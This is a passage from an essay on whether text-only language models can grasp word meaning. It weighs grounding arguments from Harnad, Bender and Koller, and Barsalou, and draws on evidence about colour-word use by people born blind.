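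That limit has as much to do with equipment as with meaning. A person who has read about zebras can't pick one out in a dark room either, and nobody would say that they don't know the word. The relevant test is whether they could pick one out with the lights on. Harnad's zebra example, Patel and Pavlick's grid experiments and the experiment with frozen models all suggest that a person or model that already has the right descriptions needs only a little contact with things to start picking them out. Bender and Koller can agree, since they allow that meaning may be learnable once the data include something besides form. They deny only that it can be learned with no such contact at all.

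Text can't supply sensory experience, and researchers disagree about whether that experience is part of a word's meaning. If Barsalou is right that sensory traces are part of a concept, a text-only model lacks part of the concept *lemon*, however well it performs. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that such traces link one representation to another and don't explain how either is about lemons. Adults born blind use colour words in ways that other people understand and accept, so a speaker can use a particular word without the experience behind it. But these adults have other senses, and no one has studied a speaker with none, so human evidence can't show whether a speaker could use words without any sensory experience.
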